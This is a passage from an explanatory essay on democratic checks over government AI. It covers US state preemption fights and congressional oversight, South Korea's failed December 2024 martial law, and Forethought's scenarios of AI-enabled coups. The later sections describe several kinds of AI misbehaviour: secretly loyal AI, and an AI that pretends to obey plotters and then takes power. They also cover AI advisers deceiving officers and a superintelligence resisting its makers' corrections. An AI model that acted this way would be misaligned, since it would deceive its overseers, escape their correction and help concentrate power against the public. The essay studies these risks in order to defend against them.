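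| What it exempts | Military, defence and national security | Defence; national security if a country chooses | National security systems, from the precautions |
| Who can change it | EU governments and the European Parliament together | The countries that join, and any of them can leave | Congress for statutes, the president for the rest |

### May the states make their own AI laws?

Madison saw federalism as a second layer of protection, and the United States is now arguing over whether it extends to AI. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year pause on enforcing many such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

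In December 2025 Trump tried to do something similar by executive order. He directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or interferes too much with trade between states. The Supreme Court made the second argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even if farmers raised them in other states. A president cannot freely add conditions to grants either, because Congress controls federal spending. The president is trying to achieve by order much of what the Senate refused to enact, so the dispute tests the separation of powers as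 well as the division of power between the federal government and the states.

Supporters of a single national rule make a reasonable case for Congress to write one. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, and complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive. A large state such as California can also in effect regulate the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. These reasons do not support blocking state laws without replacing them, which would leave the matter unregulated.

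State laws do little to restrain the federal government directly. Since 1819 the Supreme Court has held that states may not obstruct federal operations, so California could not forbid the FBI to use an AI system. But states can regulate the companies that build such systems, and they can refuse to help federal agencies use them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal programme, and most American police work for states and cities. A federal agency that wanted to run facial recognition on city cameras would need either the city's cooperation or cameras of its own.

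State laws also protect people from state officials. A 2025 Texas law, for example, bans social scoring by government bodies. In his order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI rules, except those on state governments' own use of AI. The Texas ban would therefore probably survive such a law.

Congress was still considering the question at the end of November 2026. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes a House bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would set minimum rules and let states go further. Kornbluh campaigns for stricter regulation and favours the bill. Like the other proposals she lists, it would regulate AI companies but do little to limit how government agencies use the AI they buy.

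### Expertise for legislatures, auditors and courts

People must be able to tell whether officials are following written rules. Legislatures have begun to use AI in their own work. Bills in the US House often consist of instructions such as "strike '30 days' and insert '60 days'", which are hard to understand without the statute they amend. Since 2022 House staff have had the Comparative Print Suite, which uses language-processing software to find the statute, apply the instructions and mark what would change. House lawyers used to prepare these comparisons by hand.

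This tool gives a member a better chance of noticing that a bill removes a safeguard on page 700. But it works only on legal texts, so it cannot show whether an agency is obeying the law. To check that, overseers need access to the agency's systems and enough skill to examine them.

To give Congress and the courts more technical expertise, Rozenshtein proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress defunded it in 1995. He would also train judges and let courts appoint their own AI experts. Congress depends heavily on the executive for technical advice. According to Kornbluh, the government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

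O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could also use AI to keep pace with the executive, but in Europe the law makes this slightly harder. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information site on the Act, gives software that drafts judgments as an example of high-risk AI. Careful rules for such software make sense, because a judge who signs whatever it produces cannot act as a check on anyone. But the Act therefore requires courts to take precautions that intelligence services can ignore.

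Rozenshtein also wants an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to see secret systems. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week back in office. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling on removing officials, Congress may not be able to protect a new one from dismissal.

The Government Accountability Office is safer from the president, because it belongs to Congress and only Congress can remove its head. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that, for the same reason, it cannot have executive powers. It can examine an agency's AI system and report that it breaks the law, but it cannot order the agency to switch it off.

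### Permission before use

Robodebt's victims had to show that a system already in use was wrong. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the executive to get congressional approval before using a highly capable AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a more detailed version, in which Congress would have to approve individual systems for particular functions.

A law requiring Congress to approve an AI system before the president deploys it would reduce the number of votes needed to stop the system. Today, if a president deploys a system that Congress dislikes, Congress has to pass a law against it, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the system needed approval first, a majority in either house could block it by voting no or never holding a vote. Rozenshtein's proposal to end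 emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them would have a similar effect if renewal were up to Congress.

The approval would have to be an act of Congress. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote, and a committee's permission would probably be invalid for the same reason. Congress could instead refuse to fund certain uses of AI until it had authorised them by statute.

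The president could veto the original law, so Congress has the best chance if it attaches the rule to a bill that the president badly needs. This is one reason so many rules on military AI are in the annual defence acts. Even a president willing to sign could reasonably object that Congress is slow, developers release new models every few months, and a requirement to approve each version could leave agencies with old and less secure software. It would be more practical for Congress to approve functions, such as "ranking tax returns for audit", and set tests that every new version must pass.

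In her plan for regulating companies, Kornbluh proposes deadlines for the regulator, with strict default rules that take effect automatically if it misses them, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. A similar law could end an agency's authority to use an AI system if the agency failed to publish its tests by a fixed date. Nobody in Congress would then have to win a vote against the president's party to stop the agency, although someone might still have to go to court if it kept using the system.

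### AI that reports to committees

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees and answer subpoenas automatically. They also consider AI that audits other AI without revealing secrets. Such an auditor might search an intelligence agency's complete logs and report to a committee only the number of Americans whose messages analysts had read without a court order.

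This would replace some of the information that Congress now gets from leaks. If the agency controlled the logs, officials could evade it more easily than a human whistleblower, since they could do the sensitive work on an unconnected system. The committee would need its own technicians to check what the auditor could see, and the executive could refuse them access by classifying the system. Rozenshtein expects classification to obstruct nearly every reform of this kind.

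Partisanship could make even perfect reports useless, because the majority party chairs the committees and a chair from the president's party can leave a damaging report unread. Sending every report to members of both parties would reduce this problem. A US statute from 1928 already lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, less than a majority, demand information from an agency. A federal appeals court allowed members to sue under it in 2020, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It is therefore unclear whether a court would make a president comply.

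Many rules on government AI also rely on a person to review each decision. The protection this gives depends on the reviewer's workload. A reviewer with 400 working minutes a day can spend 20 minutes on each of 20 cases. If software sends the same reviewer 1,200 cases a day, each gets 20 seconds. The reviewer can click "approve" in that time but can't open the file, and the agency can still report that a human made every decision.

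Rozenshtein warns of this kind of rubber-stamping but does not say how to prevent it. A law could cap the number of cases per reviewer, though that would lose much of the saving that made the software attractive. An auditor could also add cases with known errors to the queue and publish how many the reviewers caught.

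## South Korea's martial law of December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to stop the legislature from meeting. The legislators met anyway and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. On 3 June 2025, voters elected Yoon's main opponent to replace him. AI played no part in these events. Yoon relied on people to carry out every order he gave, and some of them did so slowly or not at all.

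The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if at least 151 of the National Assembly's 300 members demand this. Yoon's party was in the minority there, so martial law could last only if he prevented the vote. The opposition had proposed 22 motions to impeach his officials and was cutting his budget. The court that later tried Yoon found that he had decided on 1 December to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, according to the judge's summary in Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*.

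### The night of 3–4 December

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on live television. |
| 22:48 | The army starts asking for clearance to fly helicopters through restricted airspace. The Capital Defence Command repeatedly refuses because it does not know what the flights are for. |
| 23:04 | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly. Legislators climb over the fence. |
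| 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control. |
| 23:31 | The helicopters get their clearance. |
| 23:50 | Helicopters approach the Assembly. Staff inside pile furniture against the doors. |
| 00:36 | Special forces break windows and enter the main building. |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opens its session. |
| About 00:50 | Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, order commanders to break into the chamber and drag the legislators out. |
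| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law. |
| 01:06 | Soldiers cut the power to part of the basement for nearly six minutes. |
| 01:11 | The troops begin to withdraw. |
| 04:27 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and his cabinet approves this three minutes later. |

About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly's gates, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, and helicopters brought in some 240 soldiers. Other troops went to the National Election Commission because Yoon suspected fraud in that year's legislative election. Kim had also read out a list of 14 people to arrest. The trial court found that the arrest teams had orders to seize three people on the list first: the Assembly's speaker, the opposition leader Lee Jae Myung, and Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party.

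Of the 190 members who voted, 172 belonged to the opposition and 18 to Yoon's party, according to Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. The resolution had 39 more votes than it needed, so it would have failed if the police had kept another 40 members outside. The opposition had enough votes to pass it alone, but a legislature controlled by the president's party might not have held the vote.

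### Who refused and who obeyed

When it removed Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police" (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, 2025). The quoted phrase covers very different kinds of behaviour.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, refused more clearly than any other senior officer. He testified that Yoon had phoned him and told him to break down the door and drag the legislators out. Kwak considered the order illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon had given the order.

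Accounts differ on who kept the soldiers from using their weapons. Kwak said he had forbidden his officers to hand out live ammunition, but the trial court credited Yoon with ordering troops not to carry it, and reduced his punishment partly for this reason. Prosecutors alleged that Yoon had told another general to break down the doors "even if it means shooting".

The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) argues that disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers was crucial. Many soldiers learned their destination only on the way, and some later said they had deliberately moved slowly. An opposition legislator reported that troops on their way to an election commission building had stopped at rest areas, and that some had eaten noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. Several officers avoided posts in the martial law command by saying they were about to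 leave the army, according to The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*. But other soldiers reached the election commission's headquarters, where they took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had told him to help with the arrests and that he had refused. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, also said he had ignored a request to track politicians, because it was illegal without a warrant. However, Newsday (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the legislature by sending police to block it. Cho could have refused to help with the arrests and still sent police to block the legislature. But he had good reason to emphasise his refusal, just as the commanders who expected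 to face trial had good reason to emphasise their own refusals.

Mok Hyun-tae, who commanded the Assembly's police guard, restricted access as ordered but quietly let some legislators and officials in. The trial court sentenced him to three years in prison, though it accepted that he would have found it hard to judge quickly whether his orders were lawful. In July 2025 the Assembly barred troops and police from entering its building without the speaker's permission. This makes such judgments easier, because an officer can recognise a breach of the rule without knowing whether the emergency is real.

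People without any official power slowed the soldiers down too. Legislators' aides sprayed them with fire extinguishers and held the barricades, while a crowd of about 2,000 gathered outside. Lee Jae Myung livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to come. Another livestream showed an opposition spokeswoman grabbing a soldier's rifle and asking whether he was ashamed. The soldier then walked away.

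The media could keep reporting partly because officials did not carry out an order to silence them. According to prosecutors, Yoon told the interior minister to have power and water cut off at two newspapers, two broadcasters and a polling company. The head of the fire service passed the instruction on to his subordinates, but nobody acted on it.

### Impeachment, the election and the trials

Yoon was still president after the troops withdrew. An attempt to impeach him on 7 December failed because most of his party boycotted the vote, leaving 195 members present when impeachment needed 200 votes. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, including 12 from his party. The opposition had enough votes to end martial law on its own, but it needed at least eight more from Yoon's party to suspend him from office.

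The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove Yoon, which required six votes. One of its nine seats was empty. The court heard 16 witnesses and took 111 days, according to Eungi Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only as a warning about the opposition's behaviour. The judges replied that a political deadlock was not an emergency, and that he had gone far beyond a warning by sending troops to stop the Assembly. On 4 April 2025 all eight voted to remove him. ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports that the presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later.

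The constitution required a new election within 60 days, according to JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025). Voters elected Lee Jae Myung on the last possible day, 3 June.

On 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential staff stopped investigators with a court warrant from arresting Yoon. A second attempt succeeded 12 days later. On 9 July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for obstructing his arrest and for offences connected with the declaration of martial law, according to *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026). That sentence is final, but eight of the ten criminal cases against Yoon were still unresolved at the start of December 2026.

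The most serious case is for insurrection. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. It held that a president commits insurrection by using troops to paralyse the legislature for a considerable time, but that declaring martial law is not insurrection in itself. Yoon has appealed, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The court's verdict is due on 26 January 2027.

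In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, in October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence in this case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was sentenced to 23 years in January 2026 for his part in the martial law plan, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*. The Supreme Court was due to rule on Han's case on 19 November.

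These punishments are much heavier than anything officials faced over Robodebt, and should discourage other presidents from trying the same thing. But even after Yoon's life sentence, the leader of his party openly endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) describes.

### If the troops had been machines

Suppose the soldiers and police had been machines that obeyed the president, while the legislators, their staff, the crowd and the judges were the same people. No court has considered this possibility, so the comparison is an inference from what happened that night.

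The helicopters waited 43 minutes for clearance, which a machine under Yoon's control would have given at once. If everything that followed had also happened 43 minutes earlier, soldiers would have entered the building at 23:53, 55 minutes before the session opened instead of 12. The Capital Defence Command held up the flights to find out what they were for, not to defy Yoon. An automated system might also have required a stated purpose, unless the president could override it.

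At the gates, the police relaxed their blockade for a time before closing it again, and Mok let some people through. Obedient machines would have done neither, and they could also have watched the whole fence for legislators climbing over. Stopping 40 of the legislators who got in would have been enough to block the vote to lift martial law.

Inside the building, machines would have replaced both Kwak and the soldiers under him, so nobody in the chain of command would have refused to enter the chamber. Furniture barricades and fire extinguisher spray would still have caused some delay. Removing 190 people who did not want to leave could have required a good deal of violence. Yoon might not have been willing to order it, but he alone would have made that decision.

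If machines had replaced the soldiers, citizens could still have surrounded the building and blocked vehicles. But part of the citizens' influence came from talking to soldiers or shaming them, and several soldiers bowed to the crowd in apology as they left. A machine would not react this way unless its designers had built it to.

If enough legislators had reached the chamber, they could still have voted, but a vote has no effect on troops who ignore it. In 1952 a South Korean president disregarded the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law, as ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out. In 2024 the troops began to leave nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon gave in. According to prosecutors, he had told a general to keep going because he could declare martial law again, so machines that took orders only from him would have stayed.

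The impeachment, the court's ruling and the election depended in practice on martial law failing on the first night, although all three would have remained legally possible had it succeeded, and none directly depended on soldiers. An Assembly whose leaders were in military detention could hardly have found 200 votes for impeachment. The military had also tried to locate a former chief justice for possible arrest, which the Constitutional Court considered a threat to serving judges. Troops who controlled the election commission could have interfered with the next election.

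Some human forces did not side with the law, though, including the police at the gates and the presidential staff who blocked Yoon's arrest. Machines that obeyed court warrants would have made his arrest easier.

### Would the plan have failed anyway?

Yoon's plan was so poor that it might well have failed even if the troops had obeyed. The trial court called the preparations too crude to have been planned for long, and Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that this counted in Yoon's favour at sentencing. He announced martial law on television before any soldiers had reached the Assembly, which gave legislators time to get there. The order to clear the chamber came when the session was about to start or had already begun. After the vote, Kim told Yoon that he had sent about 500 troops to the Assembly, and Yoon complained that it should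 have been 1,000.

A better-prepared president might have sealed the building first and succeeded with the same reluctant soldiers. South Korea also had advantages that other countries may lack, including an opposition majority and many citizens who remembered the military dictatorship that ended in 1987. This one case therefore cannot show that refusal was decisive, or how often it would be decisive elsewhere.

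But the preparation was poor partly because commanders might have refused their orders. The trial court found that Kim had only hinted at the mission when he instructed his commanders, to keep it secret and because they might resist. This probably contributed to the confusion that night, when the officers who controlled the airspace did not know why the helicopters were coming. With machines that could not object to the plan or leak it, Kim could have explained all of it weeks ahead and rehearsed it.

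Yoon had already tried to reduce the risk of refusal at the top. His previous defence minister, Shin Won-sik, reportedly opposed martial law when Yoon raised the idea in March 2024. That September Yoon moved him to another post and appointed Kim, who had attended the same high school as Yoon. But Yoon could not replace every soldier and police officer. When legislators asked Kim at his confirmation hearing whether he would support martial law, he dismissed the idea as out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

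## Scenarios of a coup carried out with AI

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They consider what could happen if a leader could replace everyone who might refuse an order with AI. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies.

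Nobody has carried out such a coup. The scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and breaking into computer systems, and some also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. "AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, described the AI of that time as far too weak for this. Part of the gap has since closed. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous to release to the public.

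### Three ways to need fewer people

Anyone who plots a coup has to recruit others, and any recruit may refuse or report the plot. If each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6% with 100 recruits, 36% with 20 and 86% with three. The 5% is invented, but whatever the real figure, a plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could reduce the number of people needed.

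AI systems with singular loyalty openly obey one leader instead of the law or an institution. They would replace the soldiers and officials who carry out orders. Forethought expects some pressure to make military and government AI follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a head of state who commands the armed forces can ask for them openly. In one scenario, a government rushes robots into service during a confrontation with a rival power. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots will therefore obey some illegal orders, even though nobody planned a coup when designing them.

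An AI system with a secret loyalty obeys someone other than its apparent user. This would let a person outside the chain of command take over military forces without winning over any officers. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to attempt this. The army might miss the secret loyalty even after thorough testing, because it could have begun in the company's own AI systems long before the army bought anything. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could test research models only from the outside usually missed the secret loyalties built into them, while checks on the training data were much more reliable.

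If only a few people can use the most capable AI, they no longer need human strategists, lawyers and engineers, and their opponents have no equally good help. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer organisations will be able to afford to develop the best models and, once AI does most of the research, fewer people inside those organisations will need to use them. Restricting access can also be sensible. Anthropic limited Mythos to its own staff and selected outside organisations so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them, although this meant that a private company decided which organisations could use it to defend themselves.

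AI workers that obey one person, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others easier to achieve. A company head whose AI workers obey only that person could have them build secret loyalty into later systems without any employee knowing. Exclusive access to the best AI would help to hide this from auditors, whose own tools would be weaker. A secretly loyal system could then perform badly for everyone except the person it is loyal to, which would make access to its full abilities even more exclusive.

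Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030, in which the US government has merged the country's most advanced AI development into one project. The project's director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army adopts these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

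In this story, the best time to stop Reeves was when he began replacing the researchers, because they could still have noticed what he was doing and reported it. To stop him then, a legislature would have had to treat a staffing decision in a research project as a constitutional matter.

### What past coups can show

Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, over three a year worldwide. The figure comes from Powell and Thyne (2011). *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Under this definition, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed because they lasted only three days. A later count lists 491 attempts since 1950, about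 half of them successful.

This record is a poor guide to the risk in a rich democracy. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, as Forethought acknowledges, and more common in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Powell and Thyne also exclude "self-coups", in which leaders already in office seize extra powers, and removed 52 of them from their data. The figure of 200 therefore leaves out elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their own power, and Yoon's declaration of martial law would not count even as an attempt.

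Forethought concludes from past coups that a coup would not require a fully automated army. It points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But such small groups can win only if the rest of the army stays out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or a belief that the plotters have already won. The same would be true of a few hundred robots in an army that was still mostly human. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters keep the rest of the army from intervening by taking control of the AI adviser that most officers use and having it tell them all that the coup has broad support.

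### When the checks would normally act

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson divides coups into two main types. In a military coup, people within the armed forces use them to seize power. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the remaining limits on their power, often after years of backsliding.

**A military seizure** may be over in hours. South Korea's legislature acted in time partly because soldiers held back. Plotters who used machines under their control instead of soldiers could ignore a vote or a court order and cancel the next election. A legislature's best chance to prevent this would therefore come much earlier, when it decides whether to pay for military AI and on what conditions.

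A legislature might not delay the automation of its country's army, even if it has the chance. If a rival country is automating its own army, a year's delay looks dangerous, and Forethought expects people to dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. If the AI systems are secretly loyal to people planning a coup, legislators would not know there was anything to object to. Courts usually wait until someone can show harm, which nobody can do before the chain of command is abused.

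The people who operate military AI today are responsible for keeping its use legal. A fully autonomous system has no operator, so it would have to refuse illegal orders itself, even when a commander insisted they were lawful. Commanders may be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment.

**Backsliding** is slower, which gives checks and balances more chances to work. Forethought names Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as countries where it has happened without advanced AI. In its scenario for an executive coup, a head of state first puts all the most advanced AI development under a new government agency. The legislature would normally object, or at least attach conditions to the agency's funding. It might do neither if the leader's party had a majority and the leader cited national security.

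The leader then uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents. Courts could stop this, though each case might look lawful on its own. Next, the leader secretly orders a cyberattack on vital services and blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Judges would probably defer to the executive and have trouble establishing who was behind the attack. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, nobody is left who can effectively object.

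Elections continue for most of this time, but the leader's party wins them by large margins with the help of AI-designed campaigns. This is the most doubtful part of the scenario, and Forethought says it is unclear how much better than people AI will be at political strategy and persuasion. Without such large wins, voters might remove the leader halfway through. A government could also replace the electoral commission's staff with loyal AI, which would make it harder to prove that the leader had lost.

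The two types can follow one another. A leader who has already weakened the courts and legislature will find it easier to demand an army of machines that obeys only the president.

### What the scenarios rest on

Singular and secret loyalty are most dangerous if governments and armies widely use AI in jobs where people can currently refuse orders. Exclusive access could be dangerous even without such wide use, but only if a small group gets far ahead of everyone else and keeps its lead long enough to use it.

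The plotters also need AI that obeys them. Forethought warns that an AI system might pretend to obey, help with the coup and then take power for itself. Plotters who had replaced all their human supporters with AI would have nobody left to help them stop it. This risk ought to discourage a careful plotter, though perhaps not one who thinks a rival is about to act first.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control will follow. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought's military scenarios partly explain this, because they identify the soldiers and researchers whose absence removes a check. Its executive scenario explains less, because it mostly assumes that AI will be good enough to win over voters.

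### Remedies and how a ruler could remove them

Forethought thinks that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. Its proposals for government include:

- **Divided command.** No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need the approval of several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them.
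- **Several suppliers.** The armed forces should use AI from several independent developers, so that one company's secret loyalties could not spread to every weapon.
- **Rules for government use.** Officials should not use the government's AI to advance the interests of the ruling party, and the systems should follow the law.
- **Shared access.** Legislators from several parties, auditors and other trusted groups should get strategic and analytical AI as capable as the head of state's. Forethought would share weapons design and hacking abilities much less widely.
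- **Checks inside a national project.** Governments should avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. If they do merge it, they should design the project so that its leaders cannot use it to take power.

Many rulers already protect themselves by dividing command of their armed forces, setting up presidential guards or armed police outside the army's control. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that these rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

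This finding weakens the case for simply dividing command of robots among several people. If five commanders each controlled a set of robots, no set would have a human guard's interest in protecting the ruler who pays him. One set would resist another only if its commander ordered it to or its designers had built it to refuse unlawful orders. It would still matter who the commanders were, because a president who could appoint all five would control the whole force.

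Rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about a later book on the subject, De Bruin (2021) adds that rival forces make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The book deals with military coups in countries where norms against them are weaker than in the United States, so its findings may not apply to backsliding by an American president.

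A president who wanted to remove Forethought's safeguards would find some of them easier to get rid of than others:

| Safeguard | How a president could weaken it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Divided command | Change who must approve orders, or appoint loyalists to every post | A statute that fixes the chain of command |
| Several suppliers | Exclude the suppliers that refuse demands | Suppliers that all insist on the same limits |
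| Rules for government use | Withdraw rules made by presidential order | Rules passed by Congress |
| Shared access | Classify the best models as secret | Funding that depends on access for Congress |
| Checks inside a national project | Dismiss the people who do the checking | Overseers whom Congress appoints and pays |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards but argues that some would survive. For example, it says a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own. The dispute over Claude shows that this protection is weak, because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for keeping its terms and buy from a competitor.

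Forethought also argues that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. De Bruin's findings cast some doubt on this, because rival forces made coups harder but did not make attempts rarer. However, soldiers often attempted those coups because they resented the new force. Safeguards on AI might cause less resentment, especially if a government adopted them before anyone depended on the powers they restrict.

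Even a safeguard that a president can remove may give warning. If a statute requires three named officials to approve any use of armed robots inside the country, people can see when a president ignores it. The statute would be the kind of focal point that Weingast's theory requires. But the warning has to come while the army and government still have enough people to act on it.

### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

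Some writers on AI go further than Forethought and argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end liberal democracy by default, no matter who built it and even if it worked exactly as intended.

One argument starts from the idea that democracy survives because no person or group can defeat everyone else, but whoever controlled a superintelligence could. Suppose a government research agency builds one and its director decides to take over. The president could order the army to capture the agency's computers, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law requiring the director to hand over the system, but the director could ignore it. From then on, courts and elections would continue only if the director allowed them to. The result would be the same if a company or a dictatorship had built the system.

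Supporters of this view allow two possible exceptions. In the first, AI progresses slowly and is widely shared, so no new system can overpower all the existing ones together. In the second, a superintelligence protects democracy by refusing orders to violate people's rights. But the system would have to resist even its makers' attempts to change it, so they could not later correct a mistake in its idea of democracy.

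The argument is strong if one group suddenly gets very far ahead, but it is weaker evidence of how likely that is, because it assumes that a decisive lead is the normal result of building superintelligence. It also barely covers the period between building the system and gaining physical control of a country, when the director would still need electricity, buildings and other people's cooperation, and opponents might notice what was happening.

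### Rivals and slow adoption

If several developers had equally capable systems, none could easily defeat the others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the head of one AI company would find it very hard to take over a country.

Rival companies offer less protection against a president, who has legal authority over all of them and could try to merge them into a national project. They could also stop balancing one another if AI began to improve itself quickly. A three-month lead matters little when models improve slowly, but Forethought argues that it could be enormous once AI does the research. Companies keep new models to themselves for a time before release, so the public may not know how large the lead is.

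Armies may also automate too slowly for a sudden takeover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations take decades to adopt AI in fields where mistakes can kill people. Their argument is not specifically about armies, which also have to worry about falling behind an enemy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that this competition will push commanders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems. It suggests that each country insist on its adversaries keeping humans in control of their armed forces, because human disobedience has helped to prevent nuclear war. An agreement to do this might also protect each country against a coup at home, though it would be difficult to verify.

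Kapoor and colleagues consider AI a transformative technology, but think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They see institutions as an important source of stability during this period, but think they need serious reform. On this view, legislatures and courts should have years to respond as AI spreads through government.

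A coup carried out with AI does not require most of government to adopt it. Adoption seems likely to be slow in most of government, because thousands of offices have to change their procedures, but a leader could concentrate on the few units and offices that matter to a coup. DOGE showed that a small team with the president's support can bypass an agency's usual procedures. Slow adoption elsewhere would still help, because it would leave more officials in place who could refuse to cooperate after the coup.

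Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will ever produce a government without people. Their *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people. This is a good objection to the idea that one ruler could govern alone through millions of machines. It is less reassuring about coups, because the reorganisation could remove the very people who could refuse to take part in one.

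In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that predictions of permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutional forces that have helped liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. This record is evidence that democracies can adapt, but it comes from times when the state still depended on people's work.

### Fear of a coup as a reason to seize control

Warnings about coups can help people who want more power. Powell and Thyne left mere plots and rumours out of their coup data partly because governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. Governments can also use real coup attempts to justify repression. De Bruin recalls that after the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the army and public service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations.

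A president could claim that an AI company was planning to take over the country, then put loyalists in charge of the company or merge it with its competitors. This would create the kind of centralised project that Forethought warns about. The president might believe the claim, and it might be true. Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military was a milder accusation of this kind.

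Forethought wants governments to supervise AI companies more closely, which would make a coup by a company head less likely. But if the supervisors all answer to the president, closer supervision would make a coup by the president easier. Supervision is safer if Congress, the courts and independent auditors can each examine both the companies and the government's own use of AI.

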